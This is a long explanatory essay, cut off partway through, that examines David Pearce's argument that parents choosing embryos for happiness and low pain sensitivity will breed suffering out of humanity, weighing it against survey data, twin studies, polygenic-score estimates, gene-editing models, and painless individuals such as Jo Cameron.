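# David Pearce's "The Reproductive Revolution": choosing children's genes for happiness and low pain

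## What the essay argues

In the essay "The Reproductive Revolution", the British philosopher David Pearce argues that once parents can choose their children's genes, their choices, made for one child at a time, will gradually breed misery out of the human species. He gave the essay as a talk at the Touch Me Festival in Zagreb in December 2008 and signed the written text in 2009. Pearce became known for *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), a manifesto for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. In 1998 he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, which advocates using technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing.

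The text now online, BLTC's *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), differs a little from the talk because Pearce has added later figures in square brackets. These figures are not always consistent. One passage puts the cost of sequencing a genome at several thousand dollars in 2009, and another puts it at about $10,000 in 2013. HedWeb (2026), another of Pearce's sites, has a "2026" version, which the AI model Claude wrote after a one-line request from Pearce for an update, according to the site's log of the chat. That version attributes to 2008 a sentence that does not appear in the Zagreb talk, so it is a poor guide to what Pearce argued there.

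Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant experience feels at a given time. A person's tone moves up and down around an average, the hedonic set-point, which differs between people, so some are gloomy most of their lives and others cheerful. After a windfall or a bereavement, most people drift back towards their own set-point, a tendency psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Choosing children's genes for happiness depends on the fact that genes account for part of the difference between people's set-points.

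Parents could choose their children's genes through embryo screening or germline editing. In screening, a clinic makes several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), tests the DNA of each, and transfers a chosen one to the womb. The parents can pick only from the combinations that their own genes happened to produce. Germline editing removes that limit by changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, and the child's descendants inherit the change. Clinics already sell screening, sometimes with polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Making a gene-edited baby is still illegal, but a New York startup, Origin Genomics, hopes to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

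### From parental choice to rising happiness

Pearce opens with three predictions for life a thousand years from now. Suffering of any kind will be biologically impossible, and the worst moments of our descendants' lives will be better than the best moments of ours. They will not age, and digital backups will restore their brains after accidents. They will also be more intelligent than we are, both in empathy and in what IQ tests measure. Pearce concedes that all this could be completely mistaken. Most of the essay defends the prediction about suffering, and the prediction about ageing matters mainly because that defence depends on it.

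Pearce argues against Steve Jones, a geneticist at University College London, who had said in lectures and interviews that human evolution was more or less over. Natural selection works through differences in who survives to have children. Jones said that half of all children in ancient times died before the age of 20, whereas 98 per cent in the Western world now reach 21. He also thought mutation was slowing, because older fathers pass on more new mutations and most men now have no children after 35.

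Pearce does not contest these figures, but he argues that people are about to start choosing genes for the effects they expect them to have, which he calls "unnatural" selection. Both men could be right, since deaths may stop affecting which human genes are passed on just as parents start choosing them. D'Agostino (2026) makes a more cautious version of Pearce's point in *Optimized Offspring*, arguing that embryo editing ties cultural and biological evolution more closely together but that its effects on the species remain unclear.

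Pearce begins by arguing that hardly any parent, given the choice, would pass on the allele (the version of a gene) that causes Huntington's disease or cystic fibrosis. He then extends the argument to moods. He accepts that there is no single gene for depression or chronic anxiety, but he thinks very few parents would deliberately choose an allele that made low mood 5% more likely. Parents wouldn't need to study genetics, because he expects software to handle the details, much as Windows spares its users from learning machine code.

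Eliminating depression would only remove the low end of the range, but Pearce predicts that the average will also keep rising without limit. To support this, he asks readers where they would put their future child's set-point on a dial that runs up to 10. In a few straw polls over the years, which he calls unscientific, most people chose 8 or 9, and "a surprising number" chose 10. He sees motives besides kindness, since happy children are more fun to raise. He also thinks confident, resilient children are more likely to succeed, which should appeal to ambitious parents.

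The average keeps rising because each generation sees as a remedy what the previous one saw as an enhancement. Suppose everybody picks an 8 for their children. When those children grow up, 8 is ordinary, and a person at 5, which used to be ordinary, seems to need treatment. As Pearce writes, "The depressive realism of one century may become the affective psychosis of the next." The new adults then choose for their own children on a scale that has their own level as its middle.

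This works only if parents judge mood against the people around them. If they instead have a fixed level in mind, such as being cheerful on most days and grieving when there is reason to, average mood would rise to that level and stop. Pearce asserts that norms will shift but gives no reason to expect parents to use a relative standard rather than a fixed one, and he says this part is speculation.

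Attitudes to reproduction can shift quickly. BioEdge (2025) quotes researchers who cite a 1969 Harris poll in which most Americans objected to IVF. In 1978, a month after the first IVF birth to make the news, over 60% supported it. But this is a change in what people will accept, while the ratchet depends on a change in how happy they want their children to be.

Pearce describes species-wide mood enrichment as the possible result of "billions of personal reproductive decisions", each made for private reasons and without a plan for humanity. He would still like a worldwide "Abolitionist Project" to end suffering, as official United Nations policy, mainly for the sake of other animals. He wants to redesign ecosystems and rewrite the genomes of all vertebrates, which families choosing their own children's genes will never do.

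### What people say they would choose

Proper surveys exist to test the premise about parents' wishes, but few of them cover happiness. The newest is *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,467 adults in the United States and 623 in China. Its senior author, Julian Savulescu, holds that parents ought to select the child with the best prospects, a view Pearce cites in support.

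The researchers asked half of the Americans whether they would test embryos for each of four attributes if they were having IVF. According to the University of Oxford's press release for the study, *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, 79% would test for heart disease, 65% for low IQ, 58% for antisocial behaviour and 55% for vision impairment. The other half did not decide whether to test. They saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and had to choose one from each pair. A raised chance of heart disease made an embryo 40 percentage points less likely to be chosen. The drop was 36 points for antisocial behaviour and 32 for low IQ.

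So people who are reluctant to ask about a psychological trait may still care about it, which gives Pearce some support. That support is limited because the choices were imaginary and the scenarios made predictions about behaviour look far more reliable than they are. Awad and colleagues also found more willingness than earlier researchers, and they suspect much of the difference arose because they asked about *avoiding* low IQ rather than selecting for *high* IQ. People's willingness to avoid having a depressive child may differ just as much from their willingness to choose a superhappy one, and the ratchet depends on the latter.

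Polls by opponents of screening find less support for it. Brown (2025), in *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies*, reported that four in five of 1,100 US adults had at least some concern about where embryo screening might lead, and that only a small minority wanted to use it. Brown's employer, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, campaigns for restrictions. The Federalist, a partisan outlet, gave the breakdown by trait in *4 In 5 Americans Are ‘Concerned’ About Silicon Valley’s Unregulated Embryo-Screening Scheme* (2025). It reported that most people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 would outlaw screening for personality traits, while most who voted for Kamala Harris would allow it but not use it themselves. These results are awkward for Pearce, at least for now, because personality is fairly close to what he has in mind.

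Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, surveyed more than 1,400 Americans. They found that 72% approved of selecting embryos based on risk of psychiatric conditions, but only 36% approved of selecting them based on behavioural traits. It is unclear which category a hedonic set-point belongs to. People may well think of a low set-point as depression, which is a condition, and of a high one as a trait. If so, a majority would support Pearce's proposal to select against low set-points, but not his proposal to select for high ones.

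This kind of approval also changes easily. In a smaller experiment, Furrer and colleagues listed possible concerns to some participants at the start of the survey and to others at the end. Approval was 71% among those who saw the concerns at the end and 43% among those who saw them at the start. Seeing the concerns first made more people uncertain but few more opposed. The review article *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* also warns that high approval may reflect first impressions of a general idea. It describes a survey of 6,823 Americans in which 38% said they would more likely than not use screening to raise a child's educational attainment. Respondents were asked to assume that they were already having IVF and that the screening was free and safe.

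There is less evidence on gene editing. BioEdge quotes a 2016 survey covering 185 countries in which only 18% of respondents agreed with editing genes for intelligence.

The closest thing to a real test of Pearce's dial asked people about their own lives, not their children's. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions to choose their ideal level of several good things, then repeated the study in 27 countries. The happiness scale ran from 0, "only sadness, no happiness ever", to 100, only happiness and no sadness. Average ideals for happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of participants wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted perfect happiness.

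That is roughly in line with Pearce's 8 or 9, if a little lower, and it gives little support to his many 10s. Ideals were also more modest in places such as China, Japan and India than in Australia or the United States, so selection for mood would probably be stronger in some countries than in others. Hornsey and colleagues did not ask whether people would choose a higher setting for a child than for themselves.

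### Gradients of bliss

One possible objection is that people who felt wonderful whatever happened might not look after themselves. Anxiety makes people prepare, and disappointment makes them change course.

Pearce agrees that uniform bliss would be useless, and he does not predict it. In his view, a creature needs only to register that one state is better than another, and the contrast can be between "wonderful" and "not-quite-as-wonderful". His model is chronic pain, since some patients are never free of pain but still use it as a guide, moving towards whatever hurts less. Pearce imagines the reverse, with people who always feel well and are guided by dips in how well they feel. He calls these differences gradients of bliss. Even at their lowest, these people would feel better than we do at our best. They would still have states that serve the functions of anxiety and discontent, but those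 states would not feel bad.

Pearce writes that the happiest people today tend to be the most driven, while depressed people struggle to act. He admits exceptions, such as the contented idleness that opiates bring, but says there are also "hyperdopaminergic" states (dopamine is a brain chemical involved in wanting and pursuing things) in which happiness comes with planning and effort. He argues that parents and their descendants could choose this kind of happiness.

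This is a fairly good reply to the idea that happiness in itself makes people idle, but it gives less support to the full prediction. Cheerful people today still feel fear and grief, so their energy is no evidence about minds that never do. Active lives may also be partly what makes people happier. And Hornsey and colleagues mention research suggesting that many good psychological qualities begin to harm well-being at very high levels. Pearce's argument requires a dip in pleasure to command attention as urgently as distress does, including in an emergency. Chronic pain patients show that a mind can work with its whole range of feeling shifted down, but nobody has yet observed one with the whole range shifted up as far as he proposes. Physical pain is the hardest case, and he treats it separately.

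### Unplanned births and the appeal to life extension

Near the end, Pearce raises what he calls a fundamental objection, which is that most people will go on conceiving children through sex. Unplanned pregnancies are common even where contraception is easy to get, and billions of people may refuse the new methods out of religion, morality or habit. If most children still get their genes by chance, the capacity for misery will persist indefinitely. Pearce concedes that this may be so and calls it "a powerful argument."

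Later surveys suggest that it is at least as powerful as Pearce thought. Furrer and colleagues found that 82% of the Americans they surveyed had at least a slight interest in screening if they were already having IVF. Only 30% would probably or definitely consider having IVF to get the screening, and 45% probably or definitely would not. There is also evidence of religious reluctance. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, a survey of Muslim undergraduates, found that about 55% considered polygenic embryo screening unacceptable and about 20% accepted it.

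If a fraction *f* of each generation's children come from selected embryos, and selection raises a selected child's set-point by an average of *g*, the population's average rises by about *f* × *g* per generation. When *f* is 0.3, the rise is about 30% as fast as it would be if everyone took part. Partial uptake could therefore make the species happier, provided that *g* is large enough to matter, but suffering would become biologically impossible only if *f* reached 1, or very nearly.

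Pearce argues that *f* will reach 1 because ageing will end. He expects medicine to phase out ageing over the next few centuries, and nearly everyone to take the treatment. With few deaths, a growing population would eventually reach the Earth's limit, whether that is 15 billion people or 150 billion, and he thinks emigration to other stars is too far off to help. Births must then become rare, and he believes the state would have to control them. Each birth would be a momentous and carefully planned event, and parents who were themselves superhappy and superintelligent would be very unlikely to choose to create an old-style human being.

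The argument depends on several assumptions. Pearce does not defend the forecast about ageing in any detail. He refers sceptics to Aubrey de Grey's book *Ending Aging* (2007) and adds that he is more pessimistic than de Grey about the timescale. He also assumes that humanity will not destroy itself, and that people will keep organic bodies rather than upload themselves into computers, where the Earth's limits would not apply, since he sees no evidence that conventional computers can be conscious. Finally, he states "quite dogmatically" that the overwhelming majority will use anti-ageing treatment, whatever they say about death today. But when Hornsey and colleagues offered people an imaginary pill for eternal youth, the median lifespan they chose was 120 years, and only 29% wanted to live forever. Pearce could reply that people would feel differently at 119 and in perfect health, which seems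 plausible.

Without this forecast, Pearce's argument supports only the more modest claim that average happiness will rise among the descendants of parents who choose their children's genes. But the forecast also creates a difficulty that he does not address. Selection at conception changes a population only as new people replace old ones. In a full world where hardly anyone dies, most people alive would have been born before births became rare, and many of them would still carry the genes they got by chance. Ending their suffering would mean altering the genes of living adults. Pearce expects such treatments to arrive, but he lists them among the "unknowns" that complicate his argument, even though on his own forecast most of the reduction in suffering would have to come from them.

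## Can selection raise the hedonic set-point?

How fast parents' choices could make a population happier depends on *g*, the average rise in set-point for a child from a selected embryo. Pearce never estimates *g*. He assumes that set-points are partly inherited, which is well supported. He also assumes that parents will be able to tell which genes to choose, but identifying those genes is much harder than showing that set-points are partly inherited.

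### How much of well-being is inherited

Most of the evidence comes from studies of twins. Identical twins share practically all their DNA, and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike in happiness than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that genes account for.

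Bartels (2015), in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, found 30 twin and family studies whose estimates of the heritability of well-being ranged from 0 to 64%, which made firm conclusions difficult. *Genetics, personality and wellbeing* gives the average from that review as 36%, and cites another meta-analysis, of more than 30,000 twins in seven countries, that found 40%. Heritability depends on the culture, the age group and the kind of well-being studied, so there is no single true figure.

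These figures mostly describe how people felt when they filled in a questionnaire, so they partly reflect temporary moods. A set-point is the level of well-being that persists. *Swedish Well-Being* cites a heritability of 60–70% for the stable part of well-being, compared with the usual 30–40%. The higher range is the most favourable to Pearce and probably also the most relevant.

Genes do not fix the set-point for life, though. Surveys that follow the same people for years have found that some events, such as losing a job or becoming severely disabled, can leave people less happy long afterwards. Identical twins can also differ widely in life satisfaction. *Epigenome-wide association study meta-analysis of wellbeing* (Bartels, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2026) found 16 pairs, in a Dutch sample of 624 identical pairs, who were more than three standard deviations apart. The happier twins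 in those 16 pairs averaged about 31 points and the unhappier ones 11, compared with 27 for the whole sample. Some of the unhappier twins may just have been going through a bad time.

Even if the hedonic set-point were highly heritable, parents would still need to know which stretches of DNA affect it to choose an embryo. In 2008, Pearce thought researchers had begun to find them.

### The single "mood genes"

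Pearce's main example is the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA that helps control this gene, comes in a short and a long version. According to the essay on BLTC's site, people with two short copies have an 80% chance of clinical depression if they experience three or more bad events in five years, while people with the long version have a 30% chance. Pearce asks readers which version they would choose for their child.

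The idea goes back to a 2003 study in which Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events raised the risk of depression more in carriers of the short version. The study became one of the most cited papers in psychiatric genetics. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* describes the long dispute that followed. Two meta-analyses, of 5 and 14 studies, found no gene-stress interaction. A third, published in 2014, covered 81 studies and found a highly significant interaction. A later update with 51,449 participants found a small effect (odds ratio 1.18).

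Pooling published studies works badly when researchers publish mainly their successes. Among studies of this type from 2000 to 2009, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, but only 27% of replication attempts were. *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence* (2017) avoided much of this problem by registering its plan in advance and reanalysing the original data on 38,802 people. It found no significant interaction between the gene and stress in any subgroup. Stressful events strongly raised the risk of depression, but the gene did not. The paper did not rule out a modest effect in limited situations.

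Pearce's figures of 30% and 80% imply a huge effect, an odds ratio of about 9. Even if 1.18 were right, and we generously treated it as the odds ratio for a stressed person with the short version, it would raise the 30% to only about 34%.

*Do depression genes exist?* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2019) summarises the broadest test, by Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues. They tested 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression, using samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. As a group, the 18 were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. None of their best-known variants, including 5-HTTLPR, changed how strongly trauma or poverty affected people. Defenders of the older work had argued that big studies measure depression too crudely, so Border's team simulated a study in which half the diagnoses and half the trauma reports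 were random. Even that study would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for the early studies to have found. In the same data, childhood trauma was associated with 66% higher odds of depression.

Pearce was repeating a respected finding when he cited a real allele, but his hypothetical one, which makes low mood 5% more likely, has held up much better. In a scan of about 480,000 people, the strongest single variant for depression had an odds ratio of 1.044. That would raise a lifetime risk of 15% to 15.6%, a relative increase of roughly 4%. Alleles with about the effect he imagined do exist, but they are the strongest common ones, and choosing one of them would do very little for a child.

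COMT, which Pearce lists among the genes that affect sensitivity to pain, has a similar history. The enzyme it encodes breaks down dopamine and related messengers. A common variant, Val158Met, replaces one of the enzyme's building blocks, valine, with methionine. The methionine version works more slowly, which leaves more dopamine in parts of the brain. Small early studies linked it to stronger pain, and others linked it to more enjoyment of everyday events, so a parent who believed both would have had to choose between less pain and more enjoyment for their child. Later pain studies gave mixed results.

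Border's team tested 16 variants individually for links to depression, and only the one in COMT passed their threshold. Each copy of the valine version was associated with severity scores about 1.7% lower. The threshold was lenient and the team had run hundreds of tests, so this result may well be chance. If the effect is real, it is far too small for the early studies to have detected.

### Adding up small effects

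Small samples explain much of what went wrong. The median study of this type between 2000 and 2009 had 345 participants, but reliably detecting even the strongest variant from the later scan takes about 34,000. Once gene chips became cheap, researchers stopped guessing which genes mattered and tested millions of variants across the genome in very large samples. Keller concluded that depression is heritable but influenced by very many variants, each with a tiny effect. A useful prediction therefore requires a polygenic score.

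According to Bartels and colleagues, the largest analysis of well-being so far found more than 300 relevant places in the genome, which together explain only about 1% of the differences between people. They built a genetic score from about 1.2 million variants, using data on life satisfaction, positive mood, depression and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). The score explained 0.43% of the differences in well-being among 2,078 Dutch people, though the sample was small enough that the true figure could be nearer 1%. Twin studies attribute far more of the differences to genes than anybody can predict from an embryo's DNA.

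Parents choosing an embryo also need to know a variant's direct effect, meaning what the variant itself causes in the person who carries it, and these figures don't isolate that. A variant that happens to be common in a prosperous region will correlate with happiness in a national sample even if it does nothing. Selecting for it would not help a couple, because their embryos would all grow up in the same home.

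In *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025) estimated direct effects by taking the parents' DNA into account. A child receives one of each parent's two alleles at random, so the allele that was not passed on serves as a control. For depression, common variants explained 8.2% of the differences between people in the ordinary analysis but 2.5% when only direct effects were counted. The second figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Scores built from direct effects explained more than 1% of the differences in height, blood pressure, cholesterol and educational attainment, a list that does not include well-being.

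The correction sometimes favors Pearce. For well-being, Tan and colleagues found that ordinary studies tend to understate direct effects, perhaps because of who volunteers for them. A score built on better data might therefore predict differences between siblings somewhat better than expected from past results.

Personality may offer another route, since *Swedish Well-Being* reports that the genes behind personality account for nearly all the genetic differences in well-being. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) covers between 611,037 and 1.14 million people, depending on the trait, and identifies 1,260 variants. According to Nature Asia, common variants account for 7.4–10.6% of the variation in each trait. An earlier version of the study, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, found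 little or no sign that shared family environments had distorted the results. For neuroticism, however, Tan and colleagues found that direct genetic effects matched ordinary estimates rather poorly. Still, a score could conceivably explain 10% of the variation in a personality trait one day.

### What choosing an embryo would gain

The gain from picking the highest-scoring of *n* embryos is roughly

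E[max of *n*] × √(*R*²/2)

in standard deviations of the trait. *R*² is the share of the differences between people that the score explains through direct effects. Siblings vary only half as much as the population in the genes they inherit, so the formula halves it. The square root turns this variance into a standard deviation. E[max of *n*] is how far above average the best of *n* random draws falls, which is 1.16 standard deviations for five embryos and 2.51 for a hundred.

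With five embryos and an *R*² of 1%, the gain is 1.16 × 0.071, or 0.08 standard deviations. If people rate their happiness from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, that is 0.16 points. The table repeats the calculation for the Dutch score's 0.43% and for a hypothetical 10%. A couple could have a hundred embryos to choose from if biologists learned to grow human eggs from skin cells, as they already have with mice.

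| Share explained (*R*²) | Embryos | Gain in standard deviations | Gain in points out of 10 | Generations to gain one standard deviation, every birth selected | The same, 5% of births selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | 5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 18 | 370 |
| 0.43% | 100 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 9 | 170 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 12 | 240 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 6 | 110 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 4 | 77 |
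| 10% | 100 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 2 | 36 |

Most of the assumptions behind these numbers are generous. They include that all the embryos are healthy, that the chosen one becomes a child, and that the parents select only for the happiness score. Parents who also wanted to avoid heart disease would gain less happiness. The first two rows treat everything the Dutch score explains as a direct effect. The last two columns assume that the score works equally well in every generation. Selection would gradually use up the variants the score relies on, but better data would improve it over time.

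The gain for any one family would be too small to notice, but gains could accumulate over a thousand years, or about 33 generations of 30 years. If every birth were selected from five embryos, even the Dutch score would raise the average by nearly two standard deviations over that time. If only 5% of births were selected, the rise would be less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Pearce's argument therefore depends heavily on universal uptake, but he expects universal uptake only once births have become rare, and there would then be far fewer than 33 generations.

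Screening against depression works better than screening for happiness. Current scores explain up to 5.8% of the variation in susceptibility to major depression among Europeans. By the same formula, the best of five embryos would have a lifetime risk of about 11% instead of 15%. If only the 2.5% that Tan and colleagues attribute to direct effects is usable, the risk would be about 12%. Some parents might well want that, but while it would reduce depression in the next generation, it would do little to make ordinary people happier.

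Three American companies, Orchid, Nucleus and Herasight, sell polygenic scores for embryos. All three predict disease, and Nucleus and Herasight also predict intelligence. The European Society of Human Genetics and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics have advised against offering such scores to patients for now. According to *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025), many jurisdictions allow embryo testing only to prevent serious disease. A clinic there could not legally offer a happiness score even if a good one existed.

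### Editing many variants at once

Visscher and colleagues are also pessimistic about how far selection can go. They cite calculations that moving a trait by one standard deviation in a single generation would take tens of thousands of embryos per couple. Moving well-being that far would be even harder. With a score that explains 1% of the variation in well-being, the chosen embryo would have to score 14 standard deviations above the average of its siblings, and no feasible number of embryos would include one that high.

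They therefore modelled editing many variants in the same embryo instead. For each of several diseases, they took the ten known variants with the largest expected effects, assumed that these cause the disease, and calculated the lifetime risk of a person with the protective version of all ten. The risk of coronary artery disease fell from 6% to 0.1% and that of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%, but the risk of depression fell only from 15% to 9%. The largest falls depend on rare protective variants with large effects, which editing could give to everyone.

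The fall in depression corresponds to a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations in underlying susceptibility, more than choosing the best of five embryos would give. Visscher and colleagues did not model happiness, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose 300 variants with equal effects jointly explain 1% of the differences in well-being, and half of all copies in the population are already the favourable version. Each favourable copy then adds about 0.008 standard deviations. An average person has 300 of the 600 possible favourable copies, so editing in the other 300 would add about 2.4 standard deviations. Ten edits would add only 0.08, the same as choosing the best of five embryos using the score that explains 1% of the differences in well-being.

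Editing many variants at once is probably the best genetic case for Pearce. Each embryo gets a random mixture of helpful and unhelpful variants whose effects mostly cancel out, so embryos differ too little for selection to achieve much. Editing could switch all of the variants to their helpful versions. Even weak variants could then have a large combined effect, if editors knew which ones to change and could safely change hundreds of them.

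At present they can do neither. Visscher and colleagues think editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years, but they call it highly uncertain whether it will ever be practical or desirable. Editing tools sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place, which in an embryo could harm the child and its descendants. Researchers have also identified very few of the variants that cause common diseases, as opposed to those that sit near a causal one. In the model, ten edits cut the rate of coronary artery disease 32-fold, but only 9.5-fold if the top two were the wrong variants. The 300 variants for well-being have much weaker effects, so the causal ones among them should be even harder to find.

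A variant that improves mood today may also do less in the next century's environment, and Visscher and colleagues found that such changes could shrink the benefits considerably. They add that some disorders may be relative, in which case the number of cases would stay the same however many people had edited genomes. Pearce assumes something similar about low mood in his ratchet, since each generation treats what used to be ordinary as a medical condition. He could fairly answer that people would still feel better even if doctors diagnosed just as many of them.

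Origin Genomics would need a change in the law before it could use its methods to make a baby. The researcher He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in China in 2018 after trying to make them immune to HIV, went to prison. Editing the cells of people already born is further along, and regulators in Britain and the United States have approved a treatment of this kind for sickle cell disease. Visscher and colleagues note that if such treatments become cheap and safe, people could decide for themselves as adults, and editing embryos might become unnecessary for some conditions. Depression would be hard to treat this way because it involves many genes and doctors cannot easily reach brain tissue.

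The deepest biological difficulty is pleiotropy, the influence of one gene on several traits. Pearce mentions it in a list of "numerous complications" and then argues that, "other things being equal", parents will choose the kinder allele. Visscher and colleagues write that "pleiotropy is the norm in genetics", so other things are rarely equal. Some variants protect against one disease and raise the risk of another. Harmful variants may be common partly because they are useful at another stage of life or in another kind of cell, though little is known about such effects. Pearce raises a possible example when he asks whether removing the alleles behind bipolar disorder would also remove something that creative people depend on.

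Researchers can also overestimate pleiotropy. Tan and colleagues found that the genetic overlap between 22 pairs of traits changed when they counted only direct effects. The link between genes for more education and lower body weight almost vanished. Some of the apparent side effects that parents might fear or hope for could therefore come from who marries whom and where people live.

A small shift from selection probably carries little risk of this kind, since every child is already a new mixture of the parents' genes. Hundreds of edits in one direction may be riskier because they could produce a combination of variants that no human has ever had. Visscher and colleagues suggest that one answer is to allow only combinations of protective variants that already occur in living people. Under that rule, editing might make a child as cheerful as the most cheerful people today, but it could not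 reach Pearce's goal of lives whose worst moments are better than our best.

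## Pain genes and the case of Jo Cameron

Nobody has found a single gene that has a large effect on ordinary people's moods, but the loss of one gene, SCN9A, can abolish pain. SCN9A codes for Nav1.7, a channel in the membrane of pain-sensing nerve cells. When heat or pressure disturbs a nerve ending, the voltage across its membrane shifts slightly. Nav1.7 channels open in response and let in sodium ions, which enlarges the shift and helps the cell fire an impulse towards the spinal cord.

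*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. They could still feel touch, tickling and pressure, and could tell hot food from cold. Each child had two broken copies of the gene SCN9A. Cultured kidney cells given a working copy carried a sodium current at least 60 times larger than the current in cells given a broken one.

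Cox and colleagues thought the children's other senses were intact, but later researchers found that people without Nav1.7 cannot smell. According to *Sensory neuron–derived NaV1.7 contributes to dorsal horn neuron excitability* (2020), their smell-detecting nerve cells fail to release the chemical that passes the signal on. The insensitivity to pain may also be incomplete. *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* (2015) describes a 37-year-old woman, born insensitive to pain, who developed what she called pain after childbirth, apparently from nerve damage.

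Researchers still disagree about how the loss of Nav1.7 stops pain. Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification*, review evidence that the nerve fibres fail to fire, and other evidence that they release too little transmitter in the spinal cord. The body's own opioids also play a part, since the opioid blocker naloxone can partly restore pain. *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans lacking the sodium channel NaV1.7* (2021) points out that drugs that block Nav1.7 do not seem to reproduce the painlessness of people born without it.

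### Less pain, but not none

In the essay on BLTC's site, Pearce expects most parents to want "mild-to-modest pain-sensitivity" for their children. He does not want them to choose broken copies of SCN9A. One broken copy would not give a child that reduced sensitivity, because one working copy seems to be enough for ordinary pain. The parents of the Pakistani children felt pain normally, though at least some of them must have carried a broken copy. Parents who wanted something between ordinary pain and none would need subtler variants.

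The best-known candidate is a common variant in SCN9A that Frank Reimann and colleagues reported in 2010. Among people with osteoarthritis and other painful conditions, carriers of the rarer version reported more pain. Healthy volunteers with that version were also more sensitive to pain in the laboratory. Carriers had higher pain scores after operations, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The finding was biologically plausible because the rarer version makes pain-sensing nerve cells fire more readily.

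The reported link between the SCN9A variant R1150W and pain has not replicated well. In a larger sample of people with arthritic knees, other researchers found little or no link to pain scores, but carriers had 40% higher odds of reporting pain in several parts of the body. Holliday, Thomson and colleagues then compared 1,071 people who had widespread pain with about 3,200 who did not (*The non-synonymous SNP, R1150W, in SCN9A is not associated with chronic widespread pain*, 2012). The odds ratio was 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.11, which rules out a 40% increase in odds in the people they studied. The variant could still affect how intense a given pain feels, which they did not test.

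Even if Reimann's team was right, most parents would have little opportunity to use this gene to select for lower pain. The version associated with more pain makes up about 13% of copies, so roughly three-quarters of people already have two copies of the other version.

### Two ways to live without pain

Pearce accepts that lower pain sensitivity would reduce pain but not eliminate it, and that children born unable to feel pain face life-threatening complications. He suggests two long-term ways to eliminate pain while keeping the protection it provides.

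He calls the first the "Cyborg Solution". Robots can avoid damage without feeling anything, so people could use prosthetic devices or tiny machines in the body to detect damage and respond to it. They would no longer need feelings to warn them of harm, so they could be as happy as possible all the time. Pearce thinks classical utilitarians, who want to maximise total happiness, would have to prefer this option. In posts on HedWeb (2026) he suggests that AI without feelings might take over the task, but he describes this as more radical than the change he mainly explores.

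That change is the second option, which extends Pearce's gradients of bliss to physical sensation. Touching a hot stove would feel less wonderful than not touching it.

Either replacement would have to prevent the kinds of injuries suffered by people born unable to feel pain. Cox and colleagues first heard of the condition through a ten-year-old street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof. All six of the children they later examined had bitten their lips or tongues badly in their first four years, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had broken bones or bone infections that adults discovered only because the child limped or stopped using a limb. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (2010) describes three Bedouin sisters with SCN9A mutations who had burns, fractures and missing toes.

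Mckenzie and colleagues cite a series of 35 patients with a related disorder who needed 358 operations between them. That disorder involves a different gene and also prevents sweating, so not all of the harm comes from the absence of pain. But much of the surgery followed injuries the patients had not felt.

The older Pakistani children knew what should hurt, and even pretended to be in pain after football tackles, but this knowledge did not keep them safe. A device that only alerted its owner to an injury would therefore probably not be enough. It would have to pull the owner's hand away itself or give a warning that was very hard to ignore.

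These cases are a weaker test of the second option, because none of the children had dips in pleasure to warn them of injury in place of pain. But for that option to work, a dip in pleasure would have to stop a toddler from chewing her tongue and make an older child rest a broken leg for weeks, even when running about would be more fun.

### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, seems to have avoided most of these dangers. At 66 she had a bone at the base of her thumb removed in Inverness, an operation that is normally very painful afterwards. She rated her pain at 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day, although the nerve block had worn off and she had taken no painkiller but paracetamol since the operation. When she also showed no pain when pinched, her doctors looked into her history and referred her to geneticists at University College London and Oxford.

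*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes Jo Cameron's case. Surgeons had replaced her hip, which was severely worn but had not hurt. She had gone without painkillers for a broken wrist and dental work, and very hot chilli peppers gave her only a brief "pleasant glow". Tests on her hands and feet confirmed that she was less sensitive to painful heat. At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, but often forgot words mid-sentence.

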